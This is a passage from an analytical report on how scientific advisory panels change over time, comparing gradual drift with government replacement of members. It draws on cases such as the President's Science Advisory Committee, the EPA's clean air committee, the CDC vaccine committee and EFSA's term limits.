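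| International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection | Since 1992 | The sitting members; up to 14, on renewable four-year terms | Whether radio waves do harm other than by heating |

These histories contain little evidence on whether individual members changed as they served. Nobody seems to have tracked the members vote by vote, as Hansen and McMahon did at the Bank of England. The histories are more useful for assessing the other four complaints about drift.

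### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Eisenhower brought a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in November 1957, seven weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The committee met two days a month and oversaw specialized panels with several hundred more scientists. Its main function was to offset government agencies' sometimes self-serving recommendations to the president, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974).

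One of those agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration, was funding the development of a supersonic airliner. In 1963 President Kennedy proposed a 350,000-pound plane and said that insoluble technical problems, poor economics or intolerable sonic booms might justify stopping or redirecting the project. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom had grown with its weight. President Nixon commissioned two reviews, one from officials and one from outside experts under Richard Garwin, a physicist and PSAC member. Garwin's group advised him to end the contracts and withdraw government support. Nixon continued the project and kept the group's report secret, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), a chapter of the book.

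Garwin's group recommended one course of action, which is issue advocacy by Pielke's definitions. But it gave that advice privately to the president who had asked for a review, and according to Primack and von Hippel, all three of Kennedy's dangers had already come true. The group was also temporary, so long service together can't explain what its members wrote.

Garwin then became an advocate by any definition. In 1970, after Nixon's science adviser mentioned the report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and lobbied members of Congress in person. His most quoted claim was that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The figure comes from the 17-decibel gap between the airliner, rated at 125 decibels, and a jumbo jet that met the noise rules, rated at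 108. That gap is a fiftyfold difference in sound energy. But perceived loudness roughly doubles with every 10 decibels, so the airliner would have seemed about three times as loud as one jumbo jet. Both comparisons are fair, but an advocate would pick the first because it makes the airliner seem noisier.

Congress ended the programme in 1971. Garwin's inside knowledge drew attention to his views, but Primack and von Hippel think William Shurcliff, who worked in his spare time and used only public information, was perhaps the most effective scientist in the campaign.

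The dispute over missile defence followed a similar course. In March 1968, Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe argued in Scientific American that a system to protect the American population from missiles would be futile. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin later described the article as a public summary of their work on PSAC's panels. Neither man was a full member of the committee at the time. Bethe had left in 1959 and Garwin was between two terms, according to the membership list in the Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*.

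When Nixon proposed a new version of the system in 1969, several former science advisers testified against it. The committee's sitting members opposed it almost unanimously, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. In 1970 a Pentagon official told senators that a group of scientists that included opponents of the system had reported that the equipment would do its job. Two of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that they had not endorsed the Pentagon's case. In the controversies that Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when the officials had misquoted them by name. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of the book, calls going public "extraordinarily rare" because an adviser who does it risks losing all future influence.

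Although individuals campaigned, the committee did not, and its opinions had not changed much. Its members had advised Eisenhower against deploying a missile defence because the technology was inadequate, and Kennedy's science advisers gave him the same advice. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that the committee had fought similar battles entirely in secret in its first years, and said that "the new phase is the public debate."

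The historian Zuoyue Wang calls the committee's consistent attitude "technological skepticism". His book *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) shows its members doubting Kennedy's crewed space programme, Johnson's reliance on advanced weapons in Vietnam and Nixon's missile defences. In *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, a review of Wang's and other books, Hamblin (2010) comments that this attitude suited Eisenhower, who distrusted large defence budgets, far better than it suited his successors. A change of president can therefore make a panel seem to be turning into an opponent, even if its own views stay the same. Steady scepticism could still be a bias, but the committee would have had it from the beginning.

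The committee also kept taking in new members. Of the roughly 75 people on the list, only five served two separate spells, and everyone on the committee in its final year had joined in 1969 or later. At first most members were physical scientists, many of whom knew each other from wartime laboratories. By 1971 the members included the sociologist James Coleman. The members' professional interests are easiest to see in the early years, when, by Hamblin's account, the committee helped to raise federal funding for universities from $127 million in 1957 to $564 million in 1964.

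Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoir, Stever (2002), who took over as science adviser, says the immediate reason was public dissent by current and former members, "ostensibly speaking as private citizens". He thinks it simplistic to blame missile defence alone, because the National Security Council had been taking over the committee's defence work since Kennedy's time, and Johnson's White House had already begun to lose confidence in its scientists. As "ostensibly" suggests, the distinction between a panel and its members is weak. Garwin spoke for himself, but people listened partly because he had advised the president, and Nixon could hardly be expected to ignore that.

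### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) because scientists asked for restraint. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered gut bacterium might spread a cancer gene. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee asked researchers to defer the riskiest experiments and the NIH to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so that October and issued safety guidelines in 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

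Over the next few years the NIH relaxed those guidelines. It exempted some types of experiment and left more decisions to university biosafety committees, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes. Scientists had helped write the rules for their own field and then helped loosen them, which could be a sign of self-interest or learning.

The NIH committee on recombinant DNA had plenty of scientific and commercial interests it could have served. In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, a briefing for the campaign group Third World Network, Hammond (2020) objects that the NIH both funded and oversaw the research, and that the experts it appointed depended on its grants. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, a month after the NIH created the committee. Herbert Boyer, one of the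 inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes a race to clone the insulin gene in which a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules.

Even the early strictness may have been partly self-interested. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* reports that members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, and that none passed, in part because the NIH guidelines seemed to work. Scientists who wanted to avoid a law had a reason to be strict at first, and less reason once the threat of legislation had gone.

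The case for learning rests on the safety record. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and people worried less about accidental releases. A clean record under strict rules can't by itself show that looser ones are safe, but the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, so experience under each version could inform the next. Hammond cites 128 containment breaches that laboratories reported between 2004 and 2017, and there may have been more, because the reporting requirement is not legally binding. However, the scientists of 1974 had feared an outbreak, which a breach need not cause.

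Learning explains the direction of the change better than self-interest does. Biologists also depended on NIH grants in 1974, when they asked for limits on their own work. Self-interest may help explain how quickly they came to think the limits unnecessary, since the commercial stakes had grown. In the late 1970s the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee and added more people from outside science, so biologists did not make the later decisions to relax the limits on their own.

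By the early 1980s the committee was running out of work. A presidential commission's report suggested it might review plans to transfer DNA into human patients, and it accepted. This resembles Merton's goal displacement, but the idea came from outside, and the committee did not keep the work. The NIH's director proposed abolishing it in 1996, and in 1997 its role in gene therapy trials became purely advisory. In 1999 a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in one of those trials, and the following year the NIH moved the committee's review ahead of local reviews.

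The NIH narrowed the committee's role for the last time in 2016, when it adopted an Institute of Medicine inquiry's recommendation that the committee review only truly novel trials. About 1% of trials qualified after that, according to Finch and Gostin's *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (2026). Gostin chaired the inquiry. In 2019 the NIH stopped sending the committee any trials and replaced it with a panel that discussed new biotechnologies in general. That panel held its last meeting in September 2025. The NIH argued that the committee's reviews duplicated the FDA's reviews of gene therapy trials. Hammond replies that the country lost its only public forum for judging particular experiments, and notes that Gelsinger's father was among those who asked the NIH to keep it.

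The committee gave prescriptive advice from the start, so its recommendations aren't evidence that it moved away from assessment. Its oversight tightened after a death and loosened after years of safe experience, which is how a panel should respond to evidence. But the NIH made most of those decisions, so they may be better evidence about the agency than about the panel.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

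Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law in 1957 because of a dispute in which the committee was more cautious than the Atomic Energy Commission. In June 1956 the committee told the Commission that there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe. The Commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, granted a construction permit that August and at first withheld the committee's letter. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966. The 1957 law also required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and made its reports public.

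The committee kept asking for more precautions than the regulator wanted. In 1965 it urged the industry to prepare for a rupture of the pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, although the Commission's staff considered such an accident too unlikely to plan for. The next year it reviewed two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Some members argued that melted fuel could break through the containment building, and the committee called for better emergency cooling. The Commission persuaded the committee not to send a general letter about the danger and instead set up a task force.

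Deciding how unlikely an accident must be before engineers can ignore it is a value judgment of the kind Jasanoff calls hybrid. But the committee was already making similarly cautious judgments of this kind in 1956, so its requests in the 1960s are weak evidence of drift.

Opponents of nuclear power made the opposite complaint, that the committee was too close to the industry. Many members had made their careers in nuclear laboratories and companies, and the committee nearly always concluded in the end that a reactor could run "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". But the high approval rate could mean either that the members were lenient or that applicants changed their designs until the members were satisfied. Comparing the designs before and after review would help to show which.

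After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny recommended strengthening the committee by giving it a larger staff for independent analysis and no longer requiring it to review every application. The commission thought members should remain part-time, because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence.

In May 2025, President Trump went much further in that last direction as part of an effort to license reactors faster. He ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator in 1975, to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. The committee was to confine its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Kemeny's commission had also favoured selective reviews, but it would have let the committee choose its cases and given it more staff to examine them.

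### A commission that elects its own members

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) publishes limits on exposure to radio waves, which many countries apply to mobile phones and masts. It is a private scientific association based in Germany. The International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies, founded it in 1992. The federation and its member societies can nominate candidates, but the sitting members elect them, so any early bias could persist.

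The main dispute is over ICNIRP's decision to base its limits for radio waves on heating. ICNIRP starts from 4 watts of absorbed power per kilogram of body weight, averaged over the whole body, which would raise a person's temperature by about 1°C. It divides that by 50 to get its limit for the general public, 0.08 watts per kilogram, which it adopted in 1998 and kept when it revised the guidelines in 2020. That margin is generous if heating is the only danger, but nobody can say whether it is enough if weaker radio waves can cause cancer in some other way.

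In 2020 two members of the European Parliament, Michèle Rivasi and Klaus Buchner, published a report that portrayed ICNIRP as a closed circle of like-minded scientists, some with research funding from telecommunications companies. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist whose own studies link mobile phones to brain tumours, objects that its members also sit on other bodies that assess the evidence. For example, ICNIRP's first chair, Michael Repacholi, later ran the WHO's project on electromagnetic fields, which has promoted ICNIRP's guidelines.

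ICNIRP replies that it considers every kind of harm, and that the evidence for harms other than heating is not strong enough to base limits on. It also says that it chooses members for their expertise, accepts no money from industry and publishes members' declarations of interests. This reasonably answers the charge about money, but readers can't tell from a declaration of financial interests whether members prefer candidates who agree with them.

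Both sides can cite reviews by other bodies. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" on the basis of limited evidence. A WHO-commissioned review published in 2024 found with moderate certainty that mobile phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer. Its lead author, Ken Karipidis, was a member of ICNIRP, so the review is not a fully independent check. A second WHO-commissioned review, led by Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern and published in 2025, covered animal experiments and reported high certainty that exposure increased two types of tumour in male rats. That result makes it harder to dismiss harms other than heating without explanation, though it does not translate directly into a risk for phone users, because the most influential of the experiments exposed the rats' whole bodies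 for nine hours a day.

Even if ICNIRP is one-sided, it has not drifted towards alarm. Its critics accuse it of too little concern, and its basic position has hardly changed since 1998. This could be because its judgment is sound or because members elect people who share their view. To find out which, a researcher could compare the earlier publications of elected and rejected candidates.

### Why these panels are famous

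All four panels are well documented because people challenged them. In the early 1970s the National Academy of Sciences and its partner academies had nearly a thousand advisory committees, including ones on dog nutrition and the dyeing of textiles, and historians have written little about committees like those.

Famous panels can mislead anyone who tries to estimate how common drift is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 panels drift, that half of those become famous through a public quarrel, and that 5% of the other 900 do so for unrelated reasons. Then 50 of the famous panels would have drifted and 45 would not. A reader who knew only the famous panels would conclude that more than half of all panels drift, when the true figure is one in ten. Famous cases can also lead to an underestimate, because a panel that slowly adopts its sponsor's opinion offends nobody powerful and may never cause a scandal.

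These accounts come from people with their own views. Primack and von Hippel wanted more advisers to speak out, and wrote that they knew of no adviser who had publicized an unfounded concern. They mostly sided with the dissenters in the controversies they drew on. Stever served the president who had abolished PSAC, and Hammond wrote for a group that campaigns for stricter control of biotechnology.

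A single history can still refute the claim that all old panels turn into campaigners, and PSAC's long consistency on missile defence counts against that claim. But no history shows what the same scientists would have advised if they had served shorter terms, or what a different group would have said about the same airliner. Four cases also cannot show how often panels become campaigners. To estimate that, a researcher would have to draw panels at random from a full list, such as that of the US federal advisory committees, and read decades of reports that never caused controversy.

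## Do panels drift, or do governments replace their members?

A panel's opinion can change suddenly if a government dismisses its members and appoints others. Such replacement is the main alternative to drift as an explanation for why panels change. Drift should appear gradually as a panel ages, whichever party is in power. If replacement is the cause, opinion should shift suddenly when a new party takes power and shift back when the other party returns. The United States is a good place to look for these shifts, because agency heads choose most members of federal committees and can usually dismiss them at will.

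### What members' donations reveal

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, studied who sat on federal committees from 1997 to 2017. They drew 2,500 people at random from the 334,248 who served in those years, leaving out panels that review grant applications. They estimated each person's politics using a database that scores political donors by whom they give to. Scores run from about −2 for the most liberal to 2 for the most conservative, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They found scores for 1,081 of the 2,500.

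Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. The typical member was liberal under Bill Clinton, conservative soon after George W. Bush succeeded him, and liberal again under Barack Obama. A change of president equivalent to going from Obama to Bush was associated with new appointees who were 0.611 points more conservative, about the distance between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator.

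The president's influence is clear but far from total. If appointees' scores are as spread out as those of donors in general, a random Bush appointee would be more conservative than a random Obama appointee about two times in three, compared with one time in two if the president had no influence. Feinstein and Hemel detected no effect from the politics of either the current Congress or the one that had created the committee.

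Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies use committees more when the president and the agency's career staff disagree. A survey of senior civil servants put the most liberal staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the most conservative at the Defense Department. Agencies with liberal staff created 0.33 more policy committees a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.68), against an average of 1.4 across agencies. These agencies also held 14.4 more committee meetings a year (2.8 to 27.5), against an average of 24.1. The researchers call the committees a "shallow state" that political appointees use to counter the "deep state" of career officials. A committee that starts to contradict an agency's scientists may therefore be doing what the officials who appointed it wanted.

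Donations are a limited measure of members' politics. The database has no score for the 57% of the sample who had fewer than two recorded donations. If those people's politics did not vary with the president, the average shift across all members would be only about 0.26 points. Feinstein and Hemel suspect that many non-donors have strong political views too, so the true figure is probably between 0.26 and 0.61. Each person also has a single fixed score, so the scores can't show whether members' politics change as they serve.

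The sample includes committees on subjects such as tax and public land, which seldom weigh scientific evidence, but a separate check on nine committees, including the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave results consistent with the main sample. The pattern doesn't prove that presidents deliberately pick allies. Some scientists may turn down invitations from a president they dislike, which would tilt a committee even if the agency invited a balanced group.

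### When advice follows appointments, and when it doesn't

Party donations also don't measure what members think about a particular pollutant. Feinstein and Hemel describe several committees whose advice can be compared with their members' politics, and the results are mixed.

Under George W. Bush, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to lower the threshold at which lead in a child's blood is considered a concern. The administration added sympathetic experts to the agency's committee on lead poisoning, which then produced a report giving reasons not to lower it. In 2012, under Obama, the same committee called for stronger prevention and the CDC lowered its threshold. The committee's membership had changed between the two reports, and new research on lead may also explain part of the shift, so the reports alone don't show that the committee drifted towards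 regulation.

In other cases, members appointed by a Republican administration backed stricter rules. In 2007 the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee included Bush appointees whose donations leaned further right than those of Clinton's appointees. The committee still joined the agency's staff in suggesting an ozone limit as low as 60 parts per billion. Bush's EPA administrator rejected the advice and set the limit at 75. In 2001, Bush's first EPA administrator doubted that her staff had properly counted the cost of a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water. She asked for outside reviews, including one from an advisory council's working group, which found the staff's estimate credible. She then adopted the limit.

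Whoever appoints a panel therefore has more control over its membership than over its conclusions. Members' politics probably matter most when the evidence is uncertain or when the administration picks people for their known views on the question.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's science boards

The seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee review the national limits on air pollutants every five years. Congress reserved places for a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency, but Feinstein and Hemel found that these requirements did not stop the committee's politics from following the president's.

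President Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, had fought the agency's rules as Oklahoma's attorney general. In October 2017, when the term of the clean air committee's chair was expiring, he replaced her with Tony Cox, a consultant whose past clients included ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute. That month Pruitt also barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's science committees, which led two more members of the committee to leave.

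Pruitt argued that a scientist who depends on the EPA for money can't judge its work independently. This is a serious point, since the FDA counts a drug company's payments to a member's university as a conflict. A scientist with a large EPA grant might hesitate to criticize the agency's staff, or might favour findings that call for more research of the same kind.

Opponents replied that EPA grants are peer reviewed and don't depend on reaching a particular conclusion, so a grant-holder loses little by disagreeing with the agency. The ban also excluded many of the most active researchers in a field where the agency is a major source of funds. The rule's greatest weakness was that it was one-sided, since it exempted state agencies that received EPA grants and let consultants to regulated companies serve. A rule that covered every source of money would have been easier to defend as a protection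 against bias.

Courts ruled against the ban in 2020. A federal judge in New York found that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for it, and the appeals court in Washington held that the agency had not explained why it was departing from the government's ethics rules. Neither court decided whether grants bias advice.

Meanwhile, Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, had replaced five of the seven members of the clean air committee. In October 2018 the EPA's staff concluded that long-term exposure to fine particles in the air probably causes cancer. Wheeler disbanded a specialist panel that had been helping the committee review this research, and kept only Cox and the lung specialist Mark Frampton on the committee itself. Four of the five new members worked for environmental agencies in Republican-controlled states. One of them, the Texas toxicologist Sabine Lange, had already disputed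 the EPA's case for a stricter ozone limit.

Two months later, committee members published 114 pages of comments on the staff's assessment, including 69 pages of criticism from Lange. But the members showed some independence from Wheeler. Frampton defended the staff, and in April 2019 the whole committee asked Wheeler to bring back the specialist panel or appoint one with similar expertise. He refused and told them to consult individual experts as needed.

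In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the clean air committee and the larger Science Advisory Board, more than 40 people in all. He said the previous administration had damaged the boards by excluding grant-holders and closing specialist panels, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. In January 2025, about a week after Trump returned to office, the EPA's acting administrator again dismissed all the members of both boards.

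In December 2019 a majority of Wheeler's committee advised the EPA to keep its annual limit on fine particles. In March 2022 Regan's committee agreed unanimously that the same limit was too loose. New studies had appeared in the meantime, so learning may account for part of the difference. The drift theory doesn't explain it well, because most of Regan's members had not served on Wheeler's committee.

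### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. In 1964 it replaced a series of ad hoc committees that could no longer keep up with the number of vaccines, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Its recommendations affect insurance coverage once the CDC adopts them, and since 1993 it has decided which vaccines a federal programme provides for children.

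On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. Scientific American reports that he claimed the committee was plagued by conflicts of interest and had become a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry. He argued that his appointees would bring an outsider's scrutiny. Medical organizations objected that some of the appointees had a history of promoting doubts about vaccines, as Kennedy had.

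The new committee soon reversed earlier advice. Its members voted to remove thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from flu vaccines (Medical Economics, 2026). In September 2025 they recommended that children under four no longer get a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). They also weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine.

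The committee had changed much more than the evidence on these vaccines. Of the panels discussed so far, this is the clearest example of new appointments changing a panel's advice. On 5 January 2026, however, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children without waiting for the committee's advice, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee, suspended the January cuts, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), he held that the membership probably did not meet the legal requirement that federal committees be "fairly balanced". Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations*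 quotes his criticism that Kennedy replaced the old members without the committee's usual "rigorous screening".

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the government that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Government lawyers also dispute that the medical groups have legal standing to challenge appointments. But the same appeals court held in 2020, in a lawsuit over the EPA's grant rule, that judges can enforce the balance requirement, which makes it harder to argue that courts cannot review a minister's choice of advisers.

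*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three appeal judges had doubts about Murphy's order at a hearing on 6 October. The chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained in the order what legal authority he had to block the appointees. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. The committee had not met since the March ruling, and the government says it can't safely appoint new members while a court might block them too.

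The government has also changed the committee's rules. In April 2026 the CDC gave Kennedy power over nominations and appointments, according to *White House to appeal ruling blocking vaccine schedule changes* (Becker's Hospital Review). A new charter in June reduced the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. If a future committee pays more attention to vaccine risks, the new charter will be part of the reason.

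### Closures across the science agencies

Governments can also close a panel without replacing it. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to reduce the federal bureaucracy, and by the end of the year they had closed more than 100 science advisory committees, according to a Nature analysis republished in Scientific American.

| Agency | Science and health committees closed in 2025 | For comparison |
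|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | 77 | More than a quarter of its committees; it closed 2 in fiscal 2024 |
| National Science Foundation | 14 | It had 52 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | It replaced them with one general committee |
| NASA | 6 | It had 11 |

The health department had closed more than ten committees in a year only once since 1997. In 2025 it closed committees including those on organ transplantation and long COVID. Cuts continued in 2026, when NASA began to wind down the science committee of its main advisory council.

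The administration's general reason was cost and efficiency. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said that a "glut" of redundant committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. This complaint differs from Kennedy's charge against the vaccine committee, because a redundant panel isn't necessarily biased. Some of the administration's critics partly agree with it. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, says that some committees do outlive their purpose and that agencies should occasionally check whether theirs have.

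Critics object mainly to the scale of the closures and to what replaced the old committees. The mathematician Juan Meza, who sat on two of the closed panels, doubts that the Energy Department's single committee can know enough about each field it now covers. Wolinetz argues that fewer panels make government less open, since agencies use them to discuss evidence in public. She also thinks the administration designed some of its reconstituted committees, including those on vaccines and autism, to support conclusions it had already reached.

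Closing standing panels doesn't stop officials from choosing experts whose views suit them. In April 2025 the energy secretary picked five researchers who disputed the scientific consensus on climate change to write a single report, and a court later ruled that he had broken the law on advisory committees.

### When an accusation becomes a reason for dismissal

A minister who accuses a panel of bias may sincerely believe it. Ministers who take over from another party inherit advisers whom that party chose. If those advisers disagree with a minister's plans, the minister can easily conclude that they have become campaigners. President Nixon's advisers had been sceptical of missile defence since Eisenhower's time, but Nixon saw them as opponents. When Regan and Kennedy dismissed every member of their panels, each said he was restoring the panels' integrity.

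An accusation that a panel has drifted into advocacy can be sincere but wrong, and it gives the minister a convenient reason to appoint allies. The minister's motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can check whether the evidence supports the accusation and whether the remedy fits it.

Kennedy complained of conflicts of interest and excessive approval, neither of which takes years of service to develop. When it announced the dismissals, his department pointed out that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. Most of the committee had therefore served for less than 18 months, so long service can't explain its advice. A high approval rate is weak evidence that the committee approved vaccines uncritically, because it mostly considers vaccines that the FDA has already licensed, and the FDA rejects or delays others first. Better evidence would be cases in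 which the members backed a vaccine that similar panels in other countries had rejected on the same data.

The remedy didn't fit the complaint well either. If some members had conflicts, the obvious response was to remove them, or stop them voting on the products concerned, and screen their successors at least as carefully. The argument that a biased selection process had made every member suspect would justify a new process, but in Murphy's view Kennedy skipped the existing screening. Pruitt's one-sided grant rule has a similar weakness.

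The dismissed panels may still have been biased. A committee can have a real bias even when the minister attacking it wants a different bias. But when a government replaces every member at once, it destroys the best evidence of whether its accusation was true, because nobody can see what the old members would have said about the next question.

Short terms give a government an easier way to change a panel. If members leave only when their terms end, and the terms are evenly staggered, a new government can appoint half the members in half a member's term, which is one year with two-year terms and three years with six-year terms. The minister doesn't need to accuse anybody or defend a dismissal in court. Pruitt replaced the chair of the clean air committee this way, while his ban on grant-holders led to lawsuits.

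The health department made a similar calculation in 2025, saying that without dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the vaccine committee until 2028. The Biden administration had filled 13 places in a single year, so few would become vacant soon, and the department accused it of trying to lock in its own views. Long or recently renewed terms can therefore provoke a mass dismissal, particularly if ministers see the sitting members as the other party's appointees.

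Presidents don't have to wait for terms to expire to replace the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which does some of PSAC's old work. Each president since 1990 has created a new version by executive order and chosen all of its members. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, have staggered six-year terms, but in April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 of them, citing constitutional doubts about how they are appointed.

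## What do term limits and rotation change?

A term limit caps how long one person may sit on a panel, and rotation replaces members at planned intervals, all at once or a few at a time. Under either rule, members leave on a schedule, whether or not a minister likes their advice. Both should stop a panel from becoming a closed group, but each departure also removes someone who knew how the panel works. Sponsors have written many such rules but have seldom measured their effects.

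### The rules at existing panels

The European Commission's scientific committees assess risks from consumer products, pollutants and new technologies. The *Commission Decision of 5 September 2008 setting up an advisory structure* (2008) limited members to three consecutive three-year terms on any one committee. Members who reached the limit could move straight to another committee. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could extend a whole committee's terms by up to 18 months.

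The European Commission adopted its current rule, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514 of 7 August 2015 on establishing Scientific Committees* (2024), in 2015, but the EU's official journal did not publish it until 2024. The decision gives members five-year terms, and its article on terms does not cap how many they can serve. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food additives, pesticides and genetically modified crops for the EU, has also moved from three-year to five-year terms.

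| Panels | Term | Limit on service | When terms end | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific committees, 2008 rule | 3 years | Three terms in a row on one committee | Together | European Commission |
| EU scientific committees, current rule | 5 years | None in the article on terms | Together | The Commission's director-general for health and food safety |
| EFSA, 2017 rule | 3 years | Three terms ever on one panel | Together | Management board, on the executive director's proposal |
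| EFSA, panels since 2024 | 5 years | Left to EFSA's internal rules | Together | Management board, on the executive director's proposal |
| FDA committees | Up to 4 years | Former members can return as temporary members | Staggered | FDA commissioner |
| EPA Science Advisory Board | Usually 3 years | Two terms, by custom | Staggered | EPA administrator |
| UK scientific committees | Usually 3 to 5 years | Normally two terms or ten years | Varies | Minister or sponsoring agency |

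Panel members can serve longer than written term limits suggest. A 2019 law extended the terms of EFSA's sitting members until new panels were ready (EFSA, 2021), so people appointed for three years in 2018 stayed until June 2024. Someone who joined in 2012 could therefore serve twelve years under a three-term limit meant to allow nine.

Some panels also have cooling-off periods. One type makes members take a break before they return. The EU's 2008 limit on consecutive terms implied such a break, while EFSA's 2017 rule permanently barred anyone who had served three terms from rejoining the same panel. Another type requires a gap between working for industry and joining a panel. EFSA asked for two years, but only for work on the panel's subject, according to *Recruitment Errors* (2017) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The European Parliament wanted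 the gap to cover every company whose products EFSA assesses, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted it to last five years.

### When a cap finally takes effect

A term limit can have no effect for years and then remove half a panel at once. In EFSA's *Renewal of ANS and CEF Panels* (2016), staff told the management board that the three-term limit would exclude 53% of the food additives panel and 35% of the panel on flavourings, enzymes and food packaging from the term starting in 2017. EFSA had created both panels in 2008, so more than half of the additives panel had apparently served since the start.

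The staff asked the board to waive the limit. They expected the new term to last only a year, because EFSA wanted to put all its panels on one schedule. Too few newcomers might apply for so short a term, and those who did would spend much of it learning the work. These reasons are sensible, but they show how easily an agency can justify suspending a limit just when it would have a large effect. The following year, EFSA's *Adoption of the updated Management Board Decision on the establishment and operation* (2017) stopped counting terms of less than 18 months towards the limit.

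Starting some of the founding members on shorter terms would have staggered the departures, so that the limit removed a few people at each renewal instead of many at once. But the 2016 note shows why administrators dislike separate schedules. Each extra renewal of the two panels cost €160,000 and took the work of about 1.6 full-time staff. EFSA expected a single schedule to save roughly €500,000 over ten years and to give it a wider choice of experts from one call for applications.

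### Conflicts of interest across successive EFSA panels

EFSA is one of the few bodies where anyone has counted conflicts of interest on successive panels. The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) concluded that none of the four agencies it examined managed conflicts adequately, although EFSA and the European Medicines Agency had the most advanced policies. It urged the agencies to screen candidates before appointing them. The audit covered procedures up to October 2011, so it provides only a baseline for judging the effect of turnover.

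Corporate Europe Observatory's *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority have* (2013) reported that almost 60% of EFSA panel members had links to industries that EFSA regulates. The Food Packaging Forum gives the figure as 122 of 209. Corporate Europe Observatory put the share at 46% of 211 members in 2017.

The group defined conflicts of interest broadly, counting shares, consulting fees and research money from any regulated company in the past five years. It also included posts at organizations that received more than a fifth of their funds from such companies. EFSA called the 2017 figures misleading and accused the campaigners of chasing headlines, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017). The count does measure members' general closeness to industry better than it measures conflicts over a particular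 product.

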